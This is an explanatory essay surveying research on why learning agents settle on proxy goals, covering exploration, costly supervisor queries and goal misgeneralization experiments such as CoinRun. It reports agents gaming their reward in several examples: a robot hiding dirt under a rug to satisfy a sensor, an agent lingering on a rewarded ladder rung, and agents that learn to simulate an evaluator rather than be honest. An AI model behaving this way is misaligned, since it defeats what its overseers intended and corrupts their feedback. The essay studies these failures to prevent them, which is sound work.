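In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied an extreme case of this using AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that gives some probability to every computable environment and plans optimally by Bayes' rule. They showed that for any computable policy, there is a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior gives great weight to environments where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward for ever, so AIXI stays with the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some chosen threshold, however small.

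The dogmatic prior gives the actual environment a positive probability, and if AIXI departed from the policy once, it would quickly see that the predicted disaster hadn't happened. It never does so, because it calculates that the expected reward from departing is far too low. Giving some probability to every hypothesis therefore doesn't protect an agent against incomplete learning when its own actions determine what evidence it sees.

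Leike and Hutter chose their priors to produce this result, and the theorem is no evidence that typical priors are so extreme. But the storeroom calculation shows that a much milder fear can be enough. Designers may also have good reason to instil such a fear, because a robot wary of strange actions is less likely to put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The same wariness could keep it out of the storeroom.

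A trained policy can also keep following a proxy without any such calculation, because nothing has changed its behaviour if it has never encountered a situation that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal.

### Learning traps in people

People fall into similar traps in experiments. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The Limits of Learning*, asked participants to approach or avoid a series of items, some beneficial and some harmful. Participants had to work out how an item's features determined which kind it was. Those who avoided an item didn't find out what approaching it would have done.

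The true rule depended on two features together, but many participants settled on a rule that used only one. To see how such a rule can persist, suppose that only large striped items are harmful. Someone who avoids everything striped will never come to harm, and every item they approach will be beneficial. They will also miss all the small striped items, which are safe, but to find this out they would have to approach something they believe is harmful.

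Rich and Gureckis compared these participants with others who saw the outcome whether or not they approached. People with this full feedback were much more likely to learn the two-feature rule, which shows that the rule was within people's abilities. Many participants without full feedback failed to learn it because their own choices limited the evidence they saw.

Risk doesn't fully explain the mistake. Suppose a safe item earns 1 and a harmful one loses 3, and someone thinks small striped items are equally likely to be either. Approaching one loses 1 on average, but knowing the answer gains 0.5 on average for each such item that comes later. Testing one is therefore worthwhile if more than two others are still to come, so someone who reasoned this way in a long task should do it. Rich and Gureckis point to selective attention as a further cause. People who have found one feature that seems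 to work stop attending to the others, so they may never consider that small and large striped items could differ, and without that hypothesis in mind they can't calculate the value of testing it.

Liquin and Gopnik (2022) used a task of the same kind and found that young children explored more and learned more than adults. Greater exploration can thus protect a learner from the trap even without greater reasoning ability. The finding alone doesn't show whether children value information more or worry less about losses. Only a learner that explores for information would stop once it had its answer.

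### Forcing the agent to experiment

The obvious remedy is to make the agent experiment when it otherwise wouldn't. Harrison and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with their pair of straight demand lines, which cross at a price of 1.

The first bans prices too close to the crossing point. Over 10,000 customers, the seller's loss levelled off at about 40 customers' worth of profit when the ban covered prices within 0.05 of that point, and at about 7 when it covered prices within 0.2. Wider bans give the seller stronger evidence, but they can also exclude the best price. Under one of the two curves, that price is about 0.78, so a ban on everything within 0.25 of the crossing point would have ruled it out permanently.

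The second remedy makes the seller charge a test price only when its belief comes close to the trap. The best version used a test price of 0.5, the lowest allowed, and lost only about 4 customers' worth over 2,000 customers. A milder test price of 0.83 with the same trigger lost almost 15, because the seller needed many more trials to learn as much. Bolder experiments were cheaper here, although that depends on the worst outcome being a lost sale.

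Harrison and colleagues prove that both remedies keep the total loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. Without a remedy, the losses of a seller who fails to learn grow in proportion to the number of customers, unless the uninformative price happens to be the best one. But both remedies require someone to know which price is uninformative. Similarly, the designers of a cleaning robot would have to know that its routine can't separate the floor from the sensor, and which action would. Harrison and colleagues suggest a more general rule of experimenting whenever learning slows. The rule would need some refinement for a robot, since learning also slows when an agent already knows the answer or has no test available.

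Thompson sampling needs no separate rule for experimenting, because it always acts as if one hypothesis were certain. In the seller example it would charge either 3.33 or 6 and never 4, so every customer would provide evidence. At equal odds, it would earn about 0.22 less per customer than charging 4, and this loss shrinks as the seller becomes more certain. *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the probability an agent using this method gives to the truth converges to 1, which is called complete learning. No such guarantee can cover every problem. If the storeroom is bricked up, for example, a robot that samples the whole-floor hypothesis will behave the same as one that samples the sensor hypothesis.

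It isn't obvious that an agent should accept these costs. If incomplete learning is part of an optimal policy, a policy that always learns will earn less on average, at least by the agent's own prior and discount factor. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) gives the main reason to accept the costs anyway. The optimal policy does best on average over all the demand curves the seller considers possible, but the seller may face only one of them. A seller stuck with the wrong price gets no benefit from the cases in which giving up would have been right, and so may prefer guaranteed learning to the best average.

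Designers have another reason to force a test, because the agent's prior and discount factor may differ from theirs. A robot that plans only a few evenings ahead may skip a test that would benefit the office for years. Forcing the test makes sense if the designers value those years, even though the robot's calculation is correct given its discount factor.

### Rewarding novelty

Designers can add a reward for exploring instead of dictating experiments. This intrinsic reward supplements the task reward and depends on the agent's experience, for example on how unfamiliar or surprising it is. Designers then don't need to know in advance which test matters. But the agent may find new experiences that don't help it distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

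Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, examine this problem with an imaginary machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. In play mode, the display stays on and shows partly random digits and colours, but the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ring. The agent already knows the rule behind the display and can hear the alarm in both modes.

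Inspecting is clearly more informative than playing. An agent that inspects knows the rule, so it can simulate the display readings itself. An agent that plays can't work out the answer inspection would have given, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring. Viteri and colleagues generalise this comparison by defining one way of acting as exploring at least as well as another if its records can be used to reproduce, as accurately as desired, the records the other would have generated in every possible world.

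They then work out which mode an agent would choose if it maximized each intrinsic reward perfectly:

| What the reward pays for | Choice that maximizes it |
|---|---|
| Observations seen rarely so far | Play, when the reward covers 64 steps or more |
| Observations that are hard to predict | Play, at every discount factor between 0 and 1 |
| Influence over what the agent observes next | Play, at every discount factor between 0 and 1 |
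| Information gained about which world is real | Inspection, at every discount factor between 0 and 1 |

The first three rewards fail because the agent can earn each of them from the display without learning anything about the alarm. A random colour is hard to predict however well the agent understands the display, so the agent earns a reward for surprise every time. The reward for rarity shrinks as an observation recurs, but an active display still produces a greater variety of observations than a blank one. The display also responds to the agent's buttons, so the agent earns the reward for influence.

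A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing new things might spend its time watching a flickering screen and never look under a rug to find out what its cleaning reward depends on.

Rewarding changes in belief works better, but the result depends on how change is measured. In another example by Viteri and colleagues, four unknown bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can learn all four at once, or learn only three, one at a time. A reward for information gained gives 4 for the first option and 3 for the second. Another reward adds up how much the probability of each possible combination of bits changes at every step. It gives 1.875 for learning all four at once, but 1 for each bit learned separately, for a total of 3. An agent that maximizes this second reward will therefore learn three bits instead of four.

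An infinite horizon without discounting can also remove the incentive to inspect. On the alarm machine, an agent that adds up its information gain this way expects exactly two bits in either mode, because if it plays, it will eventually hear the alarm or become almost certain that there won't be one. It is therefore indifferent between the modes, although after any finite time the playing agent still lacks an answer that the inspecting agent had at the start. Viteri and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability, since the undiscounted reward for information then always ranks better exploration above worse.

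These results apply to agents that maximize their rewards perfectly, so they identify bad incentives but do not predict how a trained network would behave. Viteri and colleagues also designed a score that directly measures how well an agent's records can replace other experiments. In a small planning study, one version of the score did better than a standard belief-based reward on 18 of 22 sets of possible worlds, tied on two and did worse on two. However, they designed this comparison after inspecting the cases, and an earlier test had produced no wins. The general form of the score may be impossible to compute.

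Even a reward for the right kind of information must exceed the reward lost by running the test. A robot that gives the whole-floor hypothesis a probability of 0.2 would gain about 0.72 bits from a conclusive answer. To make clearing the storeroom worth 10 regardless of the robot's horizon, the designers would have to give it a reward of about 14 per bit. The robot would then also give up almost 14 evenings' reward to find out whether the number of pencils in a drawer was odd or even. The designers could avoid this by rewarding only information about what the reward depends on, but they would first have to specify which hypotheses count.

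## Paying a supervisor for answers

If moving the boxes is too costly for a robot, it may still be able to ask someone what its reward depends on, which takes that person's time. Krueger and colleagues formalized this trade-off as active reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees a reward only if it pays for it.

### Rewards that cost something to see

At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to observe its reward. Observing the reward incurs a fixed query cost, c. Unobserved rewards still count towards the agent's total, but it learns nothing from them. The agent tries to maximize its total reward minus its total query costs. For example, a cleaning robot would work every evening, but its supervisor would grade the work only when the robot asked.

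*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial with two cheap treatments, where a doctor's evaluation costs £5,000 per patient. If the treatments look almost equally good after 200 patients, the organisers have to decide whether another evaluation is worth £5,000.

Common exploration methods fail on this problem. Agents that use Thompson sampling or optimism never ask, for the same reason that they would never pay a technician to trace a cable. Agents that learn the long-run value of each action by trial and error learn to stop asking, even about actions they know little about, because taking an action and paying to see its reward is always worth c less than taking the same action without paying.

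Krueger and colleagues assume that the supervisor answers at once and that the agent can ask only about what it is doing now. Under the second assumption, the cleaning robot has to hide some dirt under a rug before it can find out how the supervisor would grade that. The robot could avoid this test if it were able to ask a hypothetical question. Krueger and colleagues leave hypothetical questions to future work, and note that such questions suit an agent whose description of the situation includes everything important. A supervisor in the room can notice things that a robot would leave out of its question.

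### Deciding when to ask

As with noisy tests, an agent that values answers one at a time tends to stop asking too soon. Under Krueger and colleagues' "mind-changing cost heuristic", the agent instead estimates how many answers in a row it would take to bring the second-best option level with the best. It asks if the total cost of those answers is less than an adjustable constant times the loss it expects from committing to its current favourite. If it would take 20 answers at a cost of 2 each, and the constant is 1, the agent asks if it expects to lose more than 40 by committing now.

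The researchers tested the heuristic on six options that paid out with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.7, over 10,000 rounds with a query cost of 2. It did slightly better than a method with a preset stopping time, and its results depended much less on its settings. In comparisons at query costs of 2 and 50, it never quite beat the other methods but was more reliable across the two costs.

In a task with several steps, the agent also has to decide which steps to ask about. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small tasks. In Late Fork, the agent has only one available action at each step until a choice at the end. It should ask only about the rewards at the fork, since it will collect all the others whatever it does. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and commits the agent to one of two long branches. Every reward on both branches affects which is better, so the agent should ask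 about all of them.

Krueger and colleagues tested a rule based on this idea. The number of questions it asks about each step is proportional to the value of knowing that step's reward and to the number of attempts left, and inversely proportional to the query cost. In a ten-step task much like Late Fork, this rule did better than rules that asked about every step equally often. In a chain task with a reward only at the end, it asked too many questions and did worse. When the query cost in the chain was 10, an agent that never asked did remarkably well, probably because the task was hard and the agent started with an optimistic prior. The researchers warn against treating these results as a rigorous evaluation.

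Schulze and Evans tried to calculate more directly the value of asking, by adapting the sampling method of Guez, Silver and Dayan to include simulated futures in which the agent asks. The first version hardly ever asked. Beyond the first few simulated steps, the simulated agent relied on what the real agent had already learned and ignored the answers it had just received. This made answers look useless, so the real agent didn't ask and had no better knowledge to use in the next simulation. The second version fixed this by letting the simulated agent learn from simulated answers.

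In one test, one option gave a reward 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, and each question subtracted 0.5 from the total reward. The improved agent did almost as well as possible when it had more than about 15 rounds. With 12 rounds, it didn't ask, although an ideal agent would have. Over so few rounds, a question raises the total reward only if the agent makes almost no mistakes afterwards, and most simulated futures contain mistakes. An agent can therefore skip a worthwhile question because it expects to use the answer badly.

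The improved agent also averaged 60.2 on 25 random tasks, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that asks about each action the first few times the agent takes it. On the largest version of Early Fork, with 50 attempts of five steps each, the simple rule scored 42.9 and the improved agent 32.9. The improved agent had to search a much larger set of futures with the same number of simulations, while the simple rule had more time to make up for its unnecessary questions.

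### How many questions to ask

A rough calculation shows how the number of questions should grow with the horizon. Suppose the agent asks m questions at a cost of c each, and the answers leave it with an average loss of 1/√m on each of T steps. Averages of noisy measurements behave like this, since halving the error takes four times as many measurements. The total loss is

mc + T/√m

Its derivative with respect to m is c − T/(2m^(3/2)). Setting this to zero gives

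m = (T/2c)^(2/3)

With a query cost of 1, the results are:

| Steps | Questions | Share of steps with a question | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 14% | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 292 | 2.9% | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 0.6% | 0.02 |

With a longer horizon, the agent should ask more questions but spend a smaller share of its time asking them. Raising the query cost to 10 reduces the best number of questions, m, from 292 to 63. At the best m, the agent always loses twice as much to mistakes as to questions.

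*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula more carefully, for an agent that repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options using any of a broad class of ordinary learning methods. The agent asks (TK/2c)^(2/3) questions, where K measures how quickly the learning method loses reward while it learns. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, the total loss of any method must grow at least in proportion to c^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The rough calculation gives about 1.9 times this quantity, so a better questioning strategy could reduce the constant but not the rate of growth.

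The problem is hardest when two options are nearly equal. Telling apart options whose average rewards differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² answers, at a total cost of c/Δ². Choosing the wrong option permanently loses TΔ. These two amounts are equal when Δ is (c/T)^(1/3), which is 0.1 if c is 1 and T is 1,000. If the difference is smaller, the agent does better to pick an option and stop asking. When observations are free, the agent loses only Δ each time it tries the worse option, so the worst-case loss grows only as the square root of T.

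Tucker and colleagues built stopping rules on this comparison and tested them against the mind-changing heuristic. An agent using the heuristic committed earlier, but more often to the wrong option. This did little harm when the horizon was short or the options were nearly equal, and more harm as the horizon or the difference between the options grew.

If the difference between the options stays fixed while the horizon T grows, the agent needs far fewer questions than in the worst case. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves that the loss in this setting grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of T. Each inferior option contributes in proportion to (Δ + c)/Δ², where Δ is its difference from the best option and c is the query cost. With a query cost of 1, this ratio is 6 for a difference of 0.5 and 110 for a difference of 0.1. A robot whose reward changes completely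 when it hides dirt under a rug therefore needs only a few answers to notice, provided it asks on an evening when it has hidden dirt.

Schur and colleagues also allow some questions to cost more than others. Their method can learn about an expensive option by asking about a cheaper one that resembles it. In simulations, its total loss stayed nearly constant as they raised the price of the most expensive question, while competing methods' losses rose. Similarly, the robot could ask about a small rug instead of a full storeroom if it had reason to think the supervisor would judge the two alike.

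### Why early questions can miss the point

Schur and colleagues prove that an agent in their setting loses nothing by asking all its questions first and then repeating a single action from then on. Any other plan does at least as well with its questions moved to the start, because the agent learns only by asking and the rewards don't change over time.

This is a poor plan for a robot whose office may change. If the robot asks all its 292 questions on ordinary evenings, when the sensor's reading matches the floor, its errors on such evenings may shrink as the formula assumes, but its error about rugs won't shrink at all. If someone later lays a rug, the robot will already have stopped asking questions.

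An agent can avoid this by deciding in each new situation whether it would learn something from an answer. Tucker and colleagues developed such a method and tested it on records of which news articles Yahoo showed its visitors. The agent had to pay to learn how each choice turned out, but it did as well as a model that had all the data for free. It judged how informative a situation was from a list of numbers describing the visitor and the article. This works for a robot only if its description of the office changes when dirt goes under a rug.

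### When nobody is there to ask

In a model with a query cost, the agent can always get an answer by incurring that cost. Monitored Markov decision processes remove this guarantee by adding a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor has its own state, which the agent may be able to change. In an example in *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent has to walk to a button and press it before it can see what a coin is worth. It also receives a penalty while monitoring is on.

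The example contains a small coin nearby and a large coin further away, and each step carries a penalty. An optimistic agent that hasn't seen the coins' values assumes that both are as high as possible, so it takes the nearer coin to save steps. To find out that the large coin is worth the extra steps, it would have to press the button, which earns nothing by itself. An exploration bonus for untried coins doesn't help, because the agent can collect coins repeatedly without seeing their values.

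Sometimes no action will reveal the reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task is still to do whatever the supervisor would have rewarded. An agent that treated the missing rewards as zeros would wrongly learn that its work no longer mattered.

The same paper considers an agent choosing between actions when the outcome of one will always stay hidden. Optimism about that outcome is dangerous because no observation will ever correct it if it is wrong. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about the hidden outcome and chooses another action, but it will never find out whether the hidden outcome was what the designers wanted.

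*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if the agent can never see any reward. If the agent can see some rewards, it can use them to learn a model that predicts the rest. This is useful if the situations with hidden rewards resemble the others in the ways that affect reward. But a model trained on ordinary evenings could predict a reward of either 0 or 1 for dirt under a rug, depending on whether it had learned to predict reward from the floor or from the sensor. A robot that relied on this prediction would be guessing at something it needed to ask the supervisor.

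### What an answer identifies

Like any other test, a question can favour the proxy. If the supervisor checks only the visible floor, the robot will get a 1 for hiding dirt under a rug, even if it cannot alter the source of its answers.

The supervisor can also know exactly what they want and still give misleading answers, because people often approve of a step for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses an example with three places to show how much damage this can do. At the starting point, the agent earns 0 and usually has to wait a long time before it can move on. It then reaches a halfway point, where it loses 1 at every step. It can stay there or move in one step to the goal, where it earns a large reward before returning to the start.

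Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns 19. Now suppose the supervisor's feedback gives the halfway point a reward of 1 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress:

| Behaviour | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay at the halfway point | −1 | 1 |

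The learned reward still makes the goal worth 20 times as much as the halfway point. But the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step, and the larger one only about once every hundred steps. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays at the halfway point forever, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward.

The paper describes this error as a mixture of a place's reward and its value, where value also includes the rewards that the agent can expect to follow:

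learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

The halfway point has a reward of −1 but a value of about 18.6, since a reward of 20 is one step away. With these numbers, the agent gets stuck if β is above about 0.06. The paper proves that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, makes the agent get stuck if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

A common way of learning from feedback can produce the mixture. A person compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The learning method assumes that this choice depends only on the rewards inside the clips. If the clips show single steps and the person also considers where each step leads, the learned reward matches the value and β is 1. Longer clips produce a mixture of the reward and the value. The proof for single steps assumes unlimited data, so more comparisons of the same kind won't fix the problem.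 The formula for the number of questions therefore describes how fast the agent's estimate converges, but it may converge to the wrong reward.

Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung instead of going for the key. It could return to the top rung any number of times, but completing the level would have ended the game and its rewards.

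The theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-place example, and its exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real tasks, according to the paper. But the problem seems likely in other settings where the agent can seldom return to the places people really care about and can easily return to places that are valuable only because of what they lead to.

Different questions could help an agent tell the intended goal from a proxy. Suppose a robot has learned that supervisors like to see it fetch a mop. It could ask them to compare an evening when it fetched the mop but cleaned nothing with an evening when it cleaned without the mop. Their answer would show whether they care more about the fetching or the cleaning. To ask this, the robot would first have to suspect that fetching the mop might be only a means to cleaning.

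### Agents that see no reason to ask

Any scheme in which the agent decides when to ask can fail if the agent doesn't suspect that its proxy is wrong. The agent compares the cost of asking with its own estimate of what it loses by following the proxy, and an agent that is confident in its proxy will estimate that loss to be small.

The formula for the number of questions shows how strong this effect is. If the agent asks the best number of questions, its total loss is 3c(T/2c)^(2/3). If it asks none and expects to lose e per step, its total expected loss is eT. Asking is the better choice if

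T > 27c/(4e³)

With a query cost of 1, an agent that expects to lose 0.5 per step should ask if it has more than 54 steps left. An agent that expects to lose 0.1 needs more than 6,750 steps, and one that expects to lose 0.01 needs almost seven million. Halving the expected loss multiplies the necessary horizon by eight. The calculation uses only the expected loss, so a robot that loses 1 every evening because it is wrong about the whole floor will still act as if it has almost nothing to learn if it expects to lose only 0.01.

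Designers can instead have the agent ask whenever a situation looks unfamiliar, regardless of how much it expects to lose. Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, with agents trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the end. They compared several rules for when an agent should ask a supervisor for help and found that asking consistently improved performance.

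However, under the rules that relied on its internal state, the agent tended to ask for help only after it had made a mistake. Further analysis suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin. In training, the agent could succeed by heading for the end of the level, so it didn't need to track the coin. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it without asking, possibly because the level looked familiar.

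## Training situations that separate the goal from the proxy

A policy like the CoinRun agent's can't plan a test to fill a gap in its training, so the evidence that shapes its goal depends on which situations the training contains and what the policy happens to try in them.

### Feedback covers only what the policy tries

Suppose the cleaning robot's network chooses each evening between its usual routine and clearing the storeroom. Let p be the probability that it clears the storeroom, r₁ its average reward if it does and r₀ its average reward if it doesn't. Its expected reward is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀. A network typically computes p from a score θ, using p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training moves θ in whichever direction raises the expected reward. Since p changes with θ at a rate of p(1 − p), the average push on the score is proportional to

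p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

If p is 0.5, the push is a quarter of the difference in reward, and if p is 0.01, it is about a hundredth. If p is zero, there is no push, however large the reward in the storeroom would be. The formula has no term for the cost of a test or the value of information. The robot tries the storeroom only when random variation in its actions takes it there, and that variation tends to shrink as the usual routine keeps earning rewards. If getting in takes five unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, the robot will get in about once in 100,000 attempts.

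Designers can put the evidence in the robot's way by changing its surroundings. Researchers who train agents in games call each layout a level. Suppose a share α of the levels are distinguishing, and the proxy loses Δ in each of them and nothing elsewhere. The intended goal's advantage in average reward is then

(1 − α) × 0 + α × Δ = αΔ

If dirt lies under a rug on one evening in a hundred and missing it loses a reward of 1, a robot that follows the intended goal earns on average only 0.01 more per evening than one that follows the sensor. The first robot could lose more than that by mopping clumsily.

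In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) state this arithmetic as a theorem. They scale rewards so that each level's total lies between 0 and 1, and assume that training finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α, the share of levels that separate the goal from the proxy, is no greater than ε, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in every level meets this standard. It loses at most 1 in each of those levels, so its average falls short by at most α. The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, but not how likely this is.

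An agent that reasoned by Bayes' rule would need far fewer distinguishing levels than a trained network. Even with feedback that is wrong one time in ten, ten such levels among a thousand would normally be enough for it to tell the goal from the proxy. For a trained network, those ten levels are 1 per cent of its experience, and they have an effect only if it sometimes acts correctly in them by chance.

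### The first demonstrations

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route, but during training the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

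The researchers also trained a series of agents with randomly placed coins in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the number of coins the agents missed, and larger shares reduced it further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), is an earlier account of the same experiments. One reader who commented on it estimated from the plot that the 2 per cent share had cut these failures to a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose, perhaps because they had learned that running right wasn't enough but weren't yet good at anything more complicated.

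If 2 per cent of coins were randomly placed, a policy that missed all of them would lose only 0.2 out of an average reward of 10. So a small αΔ can be enough in practice. The coin also had some influence on agents that had never seen it out of place, since they missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

The habit of going to a fixed location was harder to train away in a maze task. During training, a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner. Agents did better as this region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until it was quite large. One likely reason is that going to the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese, so following the proxy does only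 slightly worse in each training level where the cheese is not in the corner.

In a third environment, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys it found limited its reward. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

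The agents in these experiments had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. Training used the critic's estimates to judge the actor's choices. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable to distinguish staying at the wall from moving right. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor and critic had learned different proxies, so a critic that had learned the true reward would not guarantee that the actor pursued it.

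Inspecting the network did not remove the need for levels that separate the goal from the proxy either. An earlier analysis of a CoinRun network had found that the critic seemed to assign value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved, this value generally disappeared. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the earlier analysis, commented that the network came from a slightly different version of the game, so the new levels were less familiar to it than the researchers had realised.

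### Evidence the policy has not learned to use

The agent that Shah and colleagues paired with a bad guide could detect its penalties, because its network received past reward as an input along with observations of its surroundings. But the network would respond to that input only in ways favoured by training, during which an algorithm outside the network used the reward to change it. The guides in training always visited the spheres in the right order but sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent learned to follow the guide and remember the order. Abandoning a guide after a penalty would have helped it little, because following one so rarely led to a penalty. Shah and colleagues report a suggestion to train the agent with a wider range of guides, so that it learns when to copy and when not to.

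If training never stops, penalties eventually change the network's behaviour, but the correction may come late. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn continually in a small world where it earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was clumsy, it needed to get better at chopping whether the goal was to chop as fast as possible or to chop sustainably. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave most of them standing. In a version where no tree could grow back once all were gone, the agent cut them all down and could never recover. The agent's growing skill created the situation that separated the two goals, so its designers could have missed it by looking only at early training.

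Asking questions can also become a proxy. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was before answering. Gopher learned this habit from its prompt, without reinforcement learning, but a robot trained only on evenings when it needed to consult its supervisor could acquire the same habit. Its questions would then be poor evidence that it was uncertain.

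### Training on the levels with the most to lose

Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so a rare failure counts for little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an alternative based on regret, which is how much less reward a policy can expect on a level than the best policy for that level. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. The proxy's average regret, αΔ, shrinks as the distinguishing levels become rarer, but its largest regret remains Δ.

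This gives a much stronger guarantee. If the agent can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level, so its maximum regret is zero. A policy with a maximum regret of at most ε also has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of those levels it meets later. This rules out a serious loss from pursuing the proxy, but only on levels available to the training process.

Minimizing regret also avoids wasting training on unsolvable levels, such as mazes in which the cheese is walled off. Training on the levels where the policy earns least might select these mazes, but their regret is zero because no policy can earn anything in them.

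In practice, an adversary program selects levels on which the policy's regret seems high. A simple adversary samples new levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the policy on them repeatedly. Suppose it samples 10,000 levels, ten of which are distinguishing, and can store 100. If a policy that follows the proxy has its highest regret on those ten, their share of the training levels rises from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent. A more advanced adversary also makes random edits to the stored levels, which can fill the store with similar levels.

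Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training in three maze environments. One had cheese usually in the corner, another had cheese usually on a dish, and the third had keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, included 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

In the corner maze and the maze with keys and chests, ordinary training produced agents that followed the proxy unless at least around 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the goal. With the dish, about 1 per cent was enough, and training for much longer made the method slightly more robust. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

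All the regret-based methods worked in the corner maze at 1 per cent, and some worked at lower shares. The best combination paired the adversary that edits levels with an exact calculation of the highest possible reward on each level. It was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, including one level in 100,000.

Designers can rarely calculate the highest possible reward, because that requires solving every level. In practice, they can estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current average reward on a level from the highest reward it has ever earned there. If the mouse has never found the cheese on a level, both numbers are zero, so the estimated regret is zero even though the true regret is at its maximum. The adversary can therefore overlook a distinguishing level until the policy does well on it by chance, and this dependence on chance also limits ordinary training.

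This weakness appeared in the maze with keys and chests, where an agent is unlikely to earn a high reward by chance when chests are scarce. When the adversary that edits levels relied on estimated regret, it did worse in this maze than ordinary training.

Very rare levels cause a separate problem because an adversary can't store a level it has never encountered. In the main experiments, the edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could do this, the method could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the original set contained no distinguishing levels.

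The approach assumes that designers can train on distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and that the reward on those levels is correct. The second assumption would be false for a cleaning robot whose reward came from its sensor. On an evening with dirt under the rug, digging it out would only use up time, so a robot that did so would have higher regret than one that left it there. The adversary would then select more such evenings, and training on them would teach the robot to stop digging out the dirt.

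### What decides between goals that fit equally well

If training contains no distinguishing levels, α is zero and the rewards favour neither goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization. The paper applies this result to agents that learn from an evaluator's feedback. Such an agent may learn to simulate the evaluator rather than to be honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

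The outcome then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some patterns more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect this to favour proxies that use simpler features or supply rewards more often than the intended goal. Moving right is a simple rule, whereas finding a coin requires the network to recognise it first. Keys were more plentiful rewards than opened chests, in the sense that an agent could make progress by collecting keys long before it opened a chest.

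One of their experiments used two visual cues, colour and shape, so that the agent couldn't rely on position. They trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training implied that colour mattered more than shape, so whether this was a mistake depends entirely on what its designers intended.

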